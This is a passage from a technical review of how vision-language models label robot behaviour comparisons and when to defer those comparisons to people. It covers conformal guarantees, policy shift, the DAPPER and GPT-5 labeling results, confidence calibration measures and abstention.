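The guarantee concerns whether the right options remain, including "none of the above" when the policy can't do the task. Yuan and colleagues cite the final 85% success rate on the cup task as support for it, but a justified request for a physical correction also satisfies the guarantee and doesn't count as a success. When those requests are added to the successes, which gives a fairer comparison, UPS made the right decision in 90% of the cup trials before the robot learned from corrections and 85% afterwards. In simulation, the figures were 80% and 82.5%. All four are compatible with the target, given the small number of trials.

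The guarantee also holds on average, so it depends on the mix of cases. When an ambiguous request has two correct options, they can't both have a probability above 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. Half of the 80 calibration cases were ambiguous, so the 69th score must be at least 0.5 and the threshold at most 0.5. If only eight of the 80 had been ambiguous, and the VLM had given the correct option a probability of at least 0.8 in the other 72, the 69th score would have been at most 0.2 and the threshold at least 0.8. Two options can't both reach 0.8, so the robot would never offer the user a choice of bins. With probabilities of 0.42 and 0.39, no option would remain, and UPS has no stated response for that. Coverage could still be 90%, because the clear cases would all be covered.

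Similarly, the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among the decisions that the model makes alone, which would matter if someone used conformal prediction to label robot comparisons. Suppose a VLM judges 1,000 comparisons with a target of 85%, and the program defers the 500 in which both answers pass the threshold. None of those 500 can count as a miss, because the right answer is always one of the two. The target allows 150 misses, and all of them could fall among the 500 accepted labels, making 30% of those labels wrong.

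The guarantee applies to the robot's behavior only if the world model predicts outcomes correctly and the VLM describes them faithfully. If the VLM describes the block going into the left hole but the real block would jam at the edge, the VLM can choose the correct sentence and the robot will still fail. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it as one reason for the lower success on the block and nut tasks, where contact between objects is hard to predict. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person gives correct help, and UPS needs this assumption too.

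Finally, the test cases must resemble the calibration cases. They were unusually similar in the cup experiment, because Yuan and colleagues drew the test instructions from the same list of 80 that they had used for calibration. The robot proposed new movements for each test, but the VLM received no new wording. In simulation, the test instructions were new.

### How a new policy breaks the guarantee

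Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the VLM after the robot learns from corrections, because the changed policy proposes different movements. Even with recalibration, the retrained robot made a wrong movement in six of the 40 cup trials, compared with three before. In simulation, wrong movements fell from six to four. These numbers are too small to show a trend.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) measured how much damage a change in behavior can do without recalibration. It used 192 recorded steps from a real robot arm of the same make and a world model that predicted features of the next camera image. The conformal sets contained predictions close enough to the model's own, with a target coverage of 90%. Mittal and Gupta drew calibration steps mostly from small arm movements and test steps mostly from large ones, and varied how far apart the two groups were.

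| Difference between calibration and test steps | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, reweighted | Effective number of calibration steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The robot, the world model and the recorded outcomes stayed the same. Coverage fell only because large movements, which were harder to predict, became more common. The shift was artificial and targeted a known weakness of the world model, so an ordinary policy update might reduce coverage less. But a robot that goes from clumsy to skilled may change its behavior even more.

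Reweighting restored the coverage. It gives each calibration step a weight equal to its probability under the new behavior divided by its probability under the old. A step that is now three times as common counts three times as much when the program finds the threshold. A few steps receive most of the total weight, so the 500 calibration steps provide only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones (last column). The method also fails if the new policy does things that never occurred in the calibration data, since there are no such steps to reweight.

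Other work on robot control reaches the same conclusion about policy updates. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular problem in which a car's driving changes how pedestrians behave, which changes the safety margin the car needs, which changes its driving. The proposed system collects new data under each policy, recalculates the threshold, and adds a margin based on how much the next policy differs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise treats each threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its data. The added margin requires a known limit on how strongly the surroundings react to a change in the robot's actions. A similar limit seems hard to establish for a VLM, whose answer might flip after a small change in the image.

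### Why preference learning is a hard case

UPS changes its policy once, after a round of corrections, and can then recalibrate. But in preference learning, the policy changes throughout training. ROVED collects new comparisons every 3,000 robot steps, over more than 230 rounds. Recalibrating with 80 new comparisons in each round would take at least 18,400 human labels, but the whole budget for an easy task is 1,000.

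Reweighting old calibration cases would save labels, but it works poorly for long stretches of behavior because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 50-step segment, the segment's weight is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. A handful of segments would soon determine the threshold. (The shift is somewhat gentler than this suggests, because PEBBLE and its successors draw pairs from the stored record, which still contains old behavior.)

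How programs choose comparisons adds another mismatch. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and selected the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Calibrating on random pairs would give a threshold suited to easier questions than the teacher receives. Calibrating on selected pairs would fix this only until the reward models changed, because the selection depends on their predictions. In ROVED, the embedding model also changes during training, so the same pair can get a different score later.

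The accepted labels also shape the next policy, which creates a feedback loop. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that conformal sets that are valid for any fixed policy can lose their guarantee when they are used to choose the policy. Its method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. This suits a system that already works and needs careful improvement, but a tight limit would stop a robot from learning a task from scratch, because the robot has to move far from its initial behavior.

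Conformal methods are still rare in preference learning, perhaps for these reasons. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), which notes this rarity for language models, uses conformal prediction to give less reliable answers less weight in training. This avoids a fixed cutoff between accepting and deferring.

Even a finished policy may need occasional recalibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior among the reasons conformal guarantees don't strictly hold for robots in use. These changes happen slowly enough that a small sample of recent cases with human answers could reveal them. During preference learning, by contrast, the robot's behavior might change again before anyone finished labeling the sample.

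## DAPPER: GPT-5 and people judging similar robot movements

Even with a well-calibrated threshold, deferring a question to a person helps only if that person can answer it. KnowNo and UPS assume that the person can, and a scripted teacher always can. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2026) asked both people and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, which of two simulated four-legged robots held its body more like the robot in a reference video. People could not decide on many of the closest pairs, and GPT-5 did badly on ordinary ones. DAPPER generates pairs that are easier to judge, as an alternative to deferral.

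### Comparing different policies

Two clips from the same policy often show nearly the same walk, so DAPPER compares different policies with each other in rounds.

1. The program trains a new policy from scratch, so that it doesn't inherit the habits of the previous one.
2. It pairs clips of the new policy with clips of earlier policies. The teacher picks the better clip or answers "can't decide".
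3. The reward model trains on the pairs that the teacher could decide.
4. A second network, the discriminator, trains on all the pairs and learns to predict which ones the teacher can decide.
5. The next policy earns reward both for scoring well under the reward model and for being easy to tell apart from earlier policies.

PRIMT in effect throws its undecided pairs away, whereas here they still teach the program which questions to avoid.

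The discriminator is also meant to favor distinguishable pairs in step 2. Each earlier policy gets a weight of $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the predicted chance that the teacher can decide. But the experiments use $\alpha = 0.001$, so the largest possible weight is only 0.1% above the smallest. If that number is right, the choice among earlier policies is almost uniformly random, and the clearer pairs come from steps 1 and 5.

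### The human test

Five people each judged the same 105 pairs, in random order. They saw the reference video above the two candidates and could answer "left is better", "right is better" or "can't decide". They were told to consider only body height and tilt, but could weigh the two as they liked. Answers took about 7 seconds on average.

Kadokawa and colleagues define the correct answer by a target: a body height of 45 cm and no tilt. The error of a robot with features $f_k$ is

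$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{k=1}^{n} |f_k - f_k^*|$$

where $f_k^*$ is the target value, $n$ is the number of features (two in this test), and each feature is rescaled so that its full range is 1. That range is 40 cm for height and 20 degrees for tilt. The robot with the smaller error is the better one, and the gap between the two errors measures how easy the pair should be.

When the gap was small, people answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When it was above 0.4, all five people could decide on every pair. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap size, and always right when the gap was above 0.3.

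A gap of 0.4 is large. A robot standing exactly on target and one 16 cm too low have a gap of only 0.28. Tilting the second robot by 4 degrees as well raises the gap to 0.42.

Two robots can also look different when the gap between their errors is small. A level robot that is 16 cm too low and a robot at the right height that tilts by 8 degrees both have an error of 0.28, so their gap is zero. Which one is closer to the reference depends on whether height or tilt matters more. Some of the "can't decide" answers may therefore reflect this trade-off rather than trouble seeing a difference, and some of the "wrong" answers may come from people who weighed the features differently from the formula.

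### The GPT-5 test

Kadokawa and colleagues then used GPT-5 as the teacher in full training runs of up to 1,000 comparisons. They write that VLMs are overconfident and rarely choose "can't decide". (The VLM in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* rarely used its "no preference" label either.) They therefore prompted GPT-5 to estimate height and tilt in each frame, test the estimates statistically, and answer "can't decide" if neither feature differed significantly.

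The first two rows below are averages over five runs. The last two follow from them.

| | Ordinary pairs, one policy | DAPPER's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs left without a label | 46.9% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy of the labels given | 61.9% | 84.7% |
| Correct labels per 1,000 pairs | about 329 | about 647 |
| Wrong labels per 1,000 pairs | about 202 | about 117 |

The robot learned almost nothing from ordinary pairs, but with DAPPER's pairs its best policy came within 0.005 of the target on the error scale, although about 15% of the labels were wrong.

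The percentages had standard deviations of 13 to 16 points across runs. The 23-point difference in accuracy is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The two columns also come from robots that developed differently. Bad labels kept the first robot far from the target, so its later pairs came from poor behavior.

Kadokawa and colleagues interpret the result for ordinary pairs as a sign that GPT-5 avoids "can't decide". That is hard to reconcile with 46.9% of pairs going unlabeled. Overconfidence may well have been the problem before they added the statistical test, but they give no figures for GPT-5 without the test.

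### Three frames and a t-test

GPT-5 had much less visual information than the people did. Each three-second clip has 90 frames, but the model received only three, taken one second apart and reduced to a quarter of their original pixels.

The test in the prompt is Welch's t-test, which is used to check whether two averages differ by more than the scatter of the measurements would explain. If GPT-5 reads the body heights as 44, 45 and 46 cm in one clip and 47, 48 and 49 cm in the other, the test gives p = 0.02. This is below the prompt's limit of 0.1, so the difference counts as real. If the readings are instead 43, 45 and 47 cm and 46, 48 and 50 cm, the averages are the same but p is 0.14, so the difference does not count as real.

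The scatter within a clip reflects only errors that change from frame to frame. If the camera angle makes GPT-5 read every height in the second clip 3 cm too high, the scatter stays small and the test reports the error as a significant difference. The test also treats the three frames as independent measurements, but they show the same robot from the same simulated camera, and a walking body rises and falls regularly. A robot that takes exactly half a second per stride would be at the same point of its stride in all three frames, so the scatter would not reflect that movement.

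The rule has other gaps. It tests height and tilt separately, so even with independent readings, up to 19% of pairs with no real difference would show a significant difference in at least one of them. It also doesn't specify what to do when one robot is better on height and the other on tilt, and people may have found such pairs hardest. The prompt also leaves the arithmetic to GPT-5, although an ordinary program could run the test on the model's estimates without arithmetic mistakes.

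All of this comes from a single posture task. The result is better evidence that pair selection matters than of how well VLMs judge robots.

### Are the same pairs hard for both?

DAPPER's experiments suggest that they are but don't measure it. People judged clips of 25 policies that Kadokawa and colleagues had trained to preset heights and tilts, while GPT-5 judged whatever pairs came up in training. DAPPER also doesn't break down GPT-5's accuracy by how much the two movements in a pair differed.

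In RL-VLM-F, the VLM did worse on similar images, which Wang and colleagues had expected because people find similar images hard too. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) found that people's labels matched the true reward less often when the two clips' rewards were closer.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing pairs of clips of a simulated walker. One picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, and the other favors pairs that a trained network predicts will be clear. People labeled 100 pairs in each of three runs per method.

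| | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen to be clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could answer | 53% | 63% |
| Accuracy of their answers | 67% | 87% |
| Robot's final score | 266 | 421 |

The labelers were the authors themselves, who knew the tasks well, so strangers might do worse.

The S-EPOA paper also explains why selecting pairs by disagreement tends to pick hard ones. Each reward model estimates the difference in total reward between two segments, with some error, and converts it to a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the true difference is 0 and the estimates range from −1 to 1, the probabilities range from 27% to 73%. If the true difference is 3 and the errors are the same, the probabilities range only from 88% to 98%. The models are equally inaccurate about both pairs but appear to disagree much more about the evenly matched one. A deferral scheme that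 routed pairs by this disagreement would tend to send people the ones they are least able to judge.

However, what is hard for models only partly overlaps with what is hard for people. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared about 100 people per video with three vision models on whether two objects in a simulated scene would touch. The best model was right 73.2% of the time and the people 74.2%. But of the videos that either a model or the human majority got wrong, both got only about 26% wrong. Unrelated errors at those accuracy levels would give roughly 15%, so the errors overlapped somewhat, but not much. People were about 10 points better than the best model on falling dominoes and 12 points worse on linked objects. These models were not VLMs, and predicting a collision is a different task from comparing two movements, but a person can still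 sometimes answer easily where a model fails.

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave the same pairs of robot videos to three people and eight openly available VLMs, and each compared 200 pairs in two settings. The VLMs agreed with the human majority on 82.9% of pairs in one setting and 91.9% in the other, where the robots' policies differed more in skill. Neither people nor models could decline to answer. When the two clips swapped order, the models kept their choice 91.5% of the time, and on nearly tied pairs they slightly favoured the clip presented first. Models much smaller than GPT-5 thus did far better here than GPT-5 did on DAPPER's ordinary pairs, probably because a dropped cup is easier to see than a small tilt.

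### What deferral would add

If a scheme sent GPT-5's undecided pairs to a person, that person would get 469 questions out of 1,000 ordinary pairs. If they found these as hard as the closest pairs in the human test, they would answer about 188, about 150 of them correctly. This would raise the number of correct labels from 329 to about 479, still well below the 647 that GPT-5 gave on DAPPER's pairs with no human help. GPT-5's 202 wrong labels would also remain.

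The 60% figure comes from a different set of pairs, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Many of GPT-5's undecided pairs may be hard only because it saw three small frames. In that case, a person watching the whole clip might do much better, but so might GPT-5 with more frames.

A more sensible routing signal would look for pairs on which the model is unsure and the person would be sure. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, worked out a rule of this kind for robots that learn directly from people. Their example is a robot that wants to know how fast it should move, anywhere from 0 to 10 meters per second. The question that divides the possibilities evenly is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can answer. They even proved that a popular selection rule of the time gives its highest score to showing the same movement twice. Their own rule picks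 the question with the highest information gain:

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the user's answer, $\omega$ is the user's preferences, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even choice between two answers. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the user's uncertainty about it. For 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are about 1 bit, so the gain is close to zero. For 2 against 8, the robot is just as uncertain, but most users know what they prefer, so the gain is much higher. Users in Bıyık and colleagues' study found the resulting questions easier. None of the deferral schemes described so far estimates the second term.

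### The limits of clearer pairs

Favoring clear pairs too heavily can hurt learning. A version of CLARIFY that always chose the pairs most likely to be clear succeeded at turning a dial 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the normal version, probably because the pairs became too similar to one another. Kadokawa and colleagues also found that learning suffered when they gave too much weight to distinguishable pairs.

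DAPPER also uses more computation. Training a new policy takes 12 to 13 minutes per round, while a person answers the round's ten questions in just over a minute. DAPPER still finished sooner overall than the one-policy method, which needed many more rounds. In these tests, a program answered the questions and marked a pair undecidable if the gap was below a threshold taken from the human test. At the strictest threshold, 0.4, the methods that compare clips from one policy failed to reach the target within 2,000 questions.

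A robot can, to some extent, learn a fine adjustment from coarse comparisons. Suppose the ideal height is 45 cm and the user can only judge pairs whose errors differ by at least 8 cm. Offered 52 and 30, the user picks 52, so the ideal must lie above their midpoint, 41. Offered 60 and 38, the user picks 38, so the ideal must lie below 49. These two easy questions narrow the ideal to an 8 cm range, and the reward model can estimate a value near the middle.

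However, the reported final errors, including the 0.005 with GPT-5, are for the best policy from each run, and identifying that policy requires knowing the target. A user who cannot see differences of a few centimeters would not know which policy to keep.

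## Does a model's confidence track its errors on robot data?

GPT-5 still mislabeled about 15% of DAPPER's easier pairs. A person with time to check only some of its labels could use the model's confidence to choose which ones, but only if that confidence tends to be lower on wrong labels than on right ones. The closest measurements on robot data concern judgments of success or a robot's confidence in itself, so they are only indirect evidence for comparisons.

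### Three measures and ten labels

Suppose a VLM labels ten comparisons and gets three wrong.

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts the $N$ labels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

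$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of labels in bin $m$. With two bins of five, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the lower bin has 0.80 and 0.60. The gaps are 0.16 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.18.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for detecting errors measures error ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The three wrong labels have 3, 6 and 7 right labels above them in confidence, so the right label ranks higher in 16 of the 21 possible pairs. This gives an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

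The third measure is a curve of the error rate among the labels the program keeps as a person takes over more of the least confident ones.

| Labels kept | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among them | 30% | 22% | 25% | 14% | 20% | 0% |

When deferral has a fixed label budget, this curve matters most, and only its value at that budget is relevant. Here, a person who can judge three pairs catches two of the three errors. AUROC is a fair summary when the budget isn't known yet. ECE can mislead because subtracting 0.18 from every confidence would cut it to 0.02 without changing which three labels the person reviews. ECE matters when someone fixes a confidence threshold in advance without labeled cases to set it.

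### Success judgments on robot video

In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open VLM to judge whether a robot completed its task. Chen gave the model the instruction and ten frames, then read the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as the next token. Chen tested it on a robot that also appeared in training, on labs and robots that didn't, and on videos that hobbyists and researchers shared online.

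| | Familiar robot | Unseen labs and robots | Community videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 268 | 459 | 135 |
| ECE | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.027 |
| AUROC, success against failure | 0.993 | 0.890 | 0.984 |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 78.2% | 93.3% |

The first two accuracies average the rates for successes and failures. Calibration was good in familiar settings and much worse in new labs, where the model often underestimated the probability of success. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because with 459 attempts in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of no more than about 0.06 on average.

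Chen also asked general-purpose models for a probability of success, showing them only four frames. On the unseen labs, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 separated successes from failures about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.861. But at a cutoff of 0.5, GPT-6.1 Sol was 79.1% accurate and Opus 73.9%. The most likely reason for the accuracy gap is that 0.5 was a poor cutoff for Opus, which a few dozen labeled attempts could have revealed.

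These AUROCs measure how well the judge's probabilities separate successes from failures, not how well its confidence separates correct verdicts from mistakes. Suppose a judge gives two successful attempts probabilities of 0.55 and 0.20, and a failed one 0.10. Both successes rank above the failure, so the AUROC for success is 1. But the judge wrongly calls the second attempt a failure with a confidence of 0.80, while its correct verdict on the first has a confidence of only 0.55. A person who checked only the least confident verdict would miss the mistake. Chen published the individual predictions, so anyone could calculate how well confidence predicts the judge's mistakes.

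*TOPReward* (2026) asks a VLM whether a statement that the robot completed the instruction is true, and uses the probability of "True" directly as a reward. This score depends on the format of the prompt as well as on the video, and adding the usual chat formatting could substantially reduce performance. A threshold chosen for one format may therefore not suit another.

*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of model judgments checked against people, who labeled 6,500 attempts at simulated household tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the human labels on 86.1% of attempts, and a model with 8 billion parameters agreed on 82.5%. Some of the disagreements arose because the judging model added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as closing a cabinet door that was already open at the start, and misreading the task in this way gives it no reason to have low confidence.

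The simulator's own success checks agreed with people on only 69.1% of the attempts. One check passed a mug that lay on its side under a coffee dispenser, because the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper had moved away. Lyu and colleagues raised agreement to 96.8% by having the VLM write down the conditions for success before it saw the result. The poor showing of the simulator matters for the other measurements in this field, most of which take a simulator's verdict as the truth. (Simpler benchmarks may have better checks.)

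A judge's confidence that each attempt succeeded is only partly useful for comparing attempts. If a judge gives one attempt a 90% chance of having succeeded and another 20%, and its errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that only the first succeeded and a 2% chance that only the second did. In the remaining 26% of cases, both succeeded or both failed, and the judge's confidence can't be used to tell which attempt was better. Early in training, nearly all pairs are of this kind. A direct test would check a VLM's confidence in each comparison against human labels for the same pairs. No such test is reported for any of the deferral schemes described so far, and RoboJev covers only single attempts.

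### Abstention

If a VLM answered "no preference" on the pairs it would otherwise get wrong, those pairs could be deferred to humans without a numerical confidence score. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko measured how often two small VLMs do this. For each task, they took 100 images from expert runs and had the VLM compare every image with itself and with every other image in both orders, for a total of 10,000 comparisons. Ovis2 labeled the four Meta-World tasks and Qwen3-VL the three kitchen tasks. They used the simulator to determine the correct answers, counting an image as better if the object was closer to its goal or, when that was equal, if the gripper was closer to the object.

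| Task | Chose first image | Chose second image | No preference | Accuracy of labels given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Open a window | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Open a drawer | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Open a door | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 48.5% |
| Open a microwave | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 75.3% |
| Turn on a burner | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 70.2% |
| Turn on a light | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 60.4% |

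On the button and window tasks, Ovis2 never answered "no preference", even in the 100 comparisons where both images were the same. A similar tendency led Kadokawa and colleagues to give GPT-5 a statistical test. Qwen3-VL abstained more often, but still far too rarely. On the light task, sending its 707 abstentions to a person would still have left about 3,700 wrong labels.

Müller and Kudenko suggest that fewer abstentions might indicate better labels on a task. Their Meta-World figures fit this, but the kitchen figures don't, because the burner task had the fewest abstentions and only the second-best accuracy.

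The table also shows a strong bias on Meta-World, where Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80% of the time. The drawer and door labels were no more accurate than always choosing the second image, which would have been right in 49.5% of comparisons. Repeating the question with the images in the same order would not reveal this bias. The program draws the images in random order, which limits the harm in training because a preference for the second position adds noise without favoring any particular movement. On the button task, the robot learned faster from these labels combined with a reward for finishing than from a hand-designed reward.

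Some errors in the table are debatable. For example, the robot may have pulled the door further in one image but lost its grip, while in the other it still holds the handle. The simulator's rule ranks the first image higher, but a person might prefer the second.

### Disagreement between judges

Disagreement between two models varies with difficulty, at least across tasks. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, a comparison of world models for robots, two VLMs, Qwen 3.6 and InternVL 3.5, judged the same generated videos of a robot following 20 instructions. The study sorts the instructions into four levels of difficulty and reports how many trials in each set of eight each VLM judged successful. The totals below add up these results for five large world models.

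| Level | Trials | Successes, Qwen | Successes, InternVL | Trials on which they must have disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single actions, such as opening a drawer | 160 | 92% | 93% | at least 12% |
| 2: placing an object relative to another | 280 | 43% | 47% | at least 27% |
| 3: precise placement, orientation or force | 200 | 44% | 24% | at least 25% |
| 4: folding cloth and stacking blocks | 160 | 43% | 35% | at least 16% |

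The last column follows from the counts. If Qwen counts two successes in eight trials and InternVL counts seven, they disagree on at least five trials. The true figures could be higher, because even judges with equal counts may have marked different trials as successes.

At level 2, the judges disagreed on more than a quarter of the trials, but their overall success rates hide most of this because they differ by only four points. On closing the flap of a box, Qwen counted 7 successes in 40 trials and InternVL counted 27. On putting a banana in a pot, Qwen counted 24 successes and InternVL counted 9.

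Disagreement falls again at level 4, partly because both judges rejected every attempt at one of the stacking tasks. A hard task can be easy to judge if the robot obviously fails. Disagreement therefore depends on how hard the result is to see, which is closer to what a deferral scheme needs than task difficulty is.

But these videos have no human labels, so nobody knows which judge was right or how often both were wrong. The videos are also predictions from a world model and contain distorted objects that a real camera would not show. And the two judges were the pair that agreed most out of three, so another pair would probably have disagreed more.

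### A robot's confidence in its own success

Researchers have measured calibration more thoroughly for vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output motor commands. Confidence here means the model's estimated chance of completing the task rather than a judge's confidence in a label, but the results still show how calibration measures behave on robot data.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested 22 combinations of model and task set in simulation, with 500 trials each. The models choose each motor command from a fixed list of tokens, and confidence is the average probability of the chosen tokens, measured before the robot moves. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.046, for a model that succeeded in 94% of trials, to 0.381, for one that succeeded in 53%. A high success rate did not guarantee a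 low ECE, since one model that succeeded in 97% of trials had an ECE of 0.162 and so must have been heavily underconfident.

Calibration improved until about halfway through the task and then got worse. The token probabilities measure the model's confidence in its next movement. After the robot has knocked over a bottle, that confidence may be high even though the robot has no chance of success. Averaging the confidence over all steps so far usually made ECE worse, but it separated successful from failed trials better.

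*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same conflict between calibration and ranking more starkly. It estimates how familiar the robot's current situation is by training a small network on successful demonstrations to predict a random string of +1s and −1s assigned to each moment. If the data contain $n$ similar moments, the network's best prediction is the average of their strings, and the expected square of each entry in that average is $1/n$. Outputs of large magnitude therefore indicate rare situations. Two parameters, fitted on labeled trials, convert the familiarity estimate into a probability of success. The table gives results for a robot policy that succeeded in about 91% of simulated trials.

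| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| The average success rate, given to every trial | 0.017 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the policy's internal features | 0.056 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, an older measure of unfamiliarity | 0.057 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.876 |

The best-calibrated of the four methods gives every trial the same confidence score, so it can't identify which trials failed. VLAConf has the highest expected calibration error (ECE) but is by far the best at ranking trials.

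Huang and colleagues used the ranking to decide when to request help in 300 simulated trials. The robot failed 34 times without help, but only 16 times when a stronger policy briefly took over in the 30 trials that VLAConf rated riskiest. Help in 27 randomly chosen trials left 31 failures. The helper was a program, and the trials were selected using data from the whole trial after it had ended, which a working robot couldn't do. More help wasn't always better, as the success rate was 94.7% at a help rate of 10% but 92.0% at 30%.

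Huang and colleagues also ran 151 trials on a real robot arm. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.053 for putting a toy duck in a cooker, 0.101 for placing a cup and 0.158 for folding a towel. These numbers are hard to interpret because each task had only about 50 trials. For example, the robot folded the towel in half of its attempts. If 50 such attempts were split into ten bins of five, even a perfectly calibrated model that gave each attempt a probability near one half would have an ECE of about 0.19 by chance.

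### Recalibrating on labeled robot data

Platt scaling, the standard way to correct miscalibration, replaces each confidence $c$ with

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha c + \beta)}}$$

and chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit a set of labeled cases. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the order stays the same.

Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate pair of Platt scaling parameters for each dimension of the robot's movement, such as wrist rotation or the gripper, because expected calibration error (ECE) differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. With 100 labeled trials, this lowered ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with ordinary Platt scaling. It can also change how predictions rank by confidence, since some dimensions gain influence over the average confidence, but they judged the method by its calibration error.

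One remedy that needs no labels is to average the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction. For one model, this reduced ECE by 40%, from 0.088 to 0.053, but reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, by only 3%. The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates successes from failures, so the averaging seems to have corrected the general level of confidence more than it helped to identify individual failures.

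Corrections to a model's confidence may not carry over to new settings. Chen's extra training on robot videos reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on the familiar robot from 0.114 to 0.032. On data from unseen labs, the trained model separated successes from failures no better than the original, with an AUROC of 0.890 against 0.900. Chen recommends labeling some local examples before choosing a threshold.

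### Asking in both orders

Tu and colleagues found that discarding pairs on which a model contradicts itself after a swap raised label accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Müller and Kudenko's totals show that the benefit can be much larger, or negative.

Each of the 4,950 pairs of different images appears twice in the data, once in each order. If the two answers contradict each other, exactly one is right. If they are consistent, both are right or both are wrong, and exactly one of them names the first image. On the window task, Ovis2 named the first image only 639 times, so at most 639 pairs got consistent answers. It gave 5,470 right answers, 520 more than one per pair. Only consistent pairs can produce this surplus, so pairs with two right answers must outnumber pairs with two wrong answers by 520. At least 90% of the consistent pairs were therefore right. The same reasoning, with an allowance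 for the few abstentions, gives limits for the other tasks.

| Task | Pairs with consistent answers | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window | at most 13% | at least 90% |
| Press a button | at most 39% | at least 75% |
| Open a door | at most 23% | at most 46% |
| Open a drawer | at most 12% | at most 39% |

On the window task, the swap turns nearly useless labels into good ones but discards at least 87% of the pairs. On the drawer task, it makes the labels worse, because removing the model's preference for the second image leaves a consistent mistake about the drawer. Müller and Kudenko suspect that the bright green drawer and the oddly shaped door handle looked unlike anything in the model's training data.

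A program can't tell from consistency alone that the labels are more accurate on the window task than on the drawer task, but a person could find this out with little effort by checking 20 consistent pairs from each. About 18 of the labels would be right on the window task and no more than about 8 on the drawer task.

### Training a router

Researchers can train a separate model to predict where a human label would help, instead of relying on a model's own confidence. Miranda and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hybrid Preferences*, but for language tasks rather than robot tasks.

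The expected benefit of deferring a pair is the model's chance of error minus the person's. Suppose a VLM has a 40% chance of mislabeling two nearly identical movements, and a person has a 35% chance. On another pair, an object is partly hidden in the VLM's three frames but visible in the full clip, so the VLM has a 25% chance of error and the person has a 2% chance. A queue sorted by the VLM's confidence would send the first pair before the second, even though a human label reduces the chance of error by 5 percentage points on the first and 23 on the second. Deferring some questions gains nothing because the person can't answer them either. In 65 of 200 cases from Chen's community videos, the person who labeled them couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded.

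Learning this difference requires pairs labeled by both the model and people, and some way to know when the people were wrong. Predicting the model's errors alone may take many labels. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a logistic regression trained directly on labeled successes and failures reached an AUROC of 0.731. VLAConf reached 0.876 with a scoring network trained without any failures, and used the labeled trials only to fit its last two parameters.

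## How much human effort deferral saves

The improvement in labels from deferral depends on how much human answers reduce the chance of error, averaged over the deferred pairs. The effort it saves also depends on how long people take to answer, which published results rarely measure.

### The arithmetic of deferral

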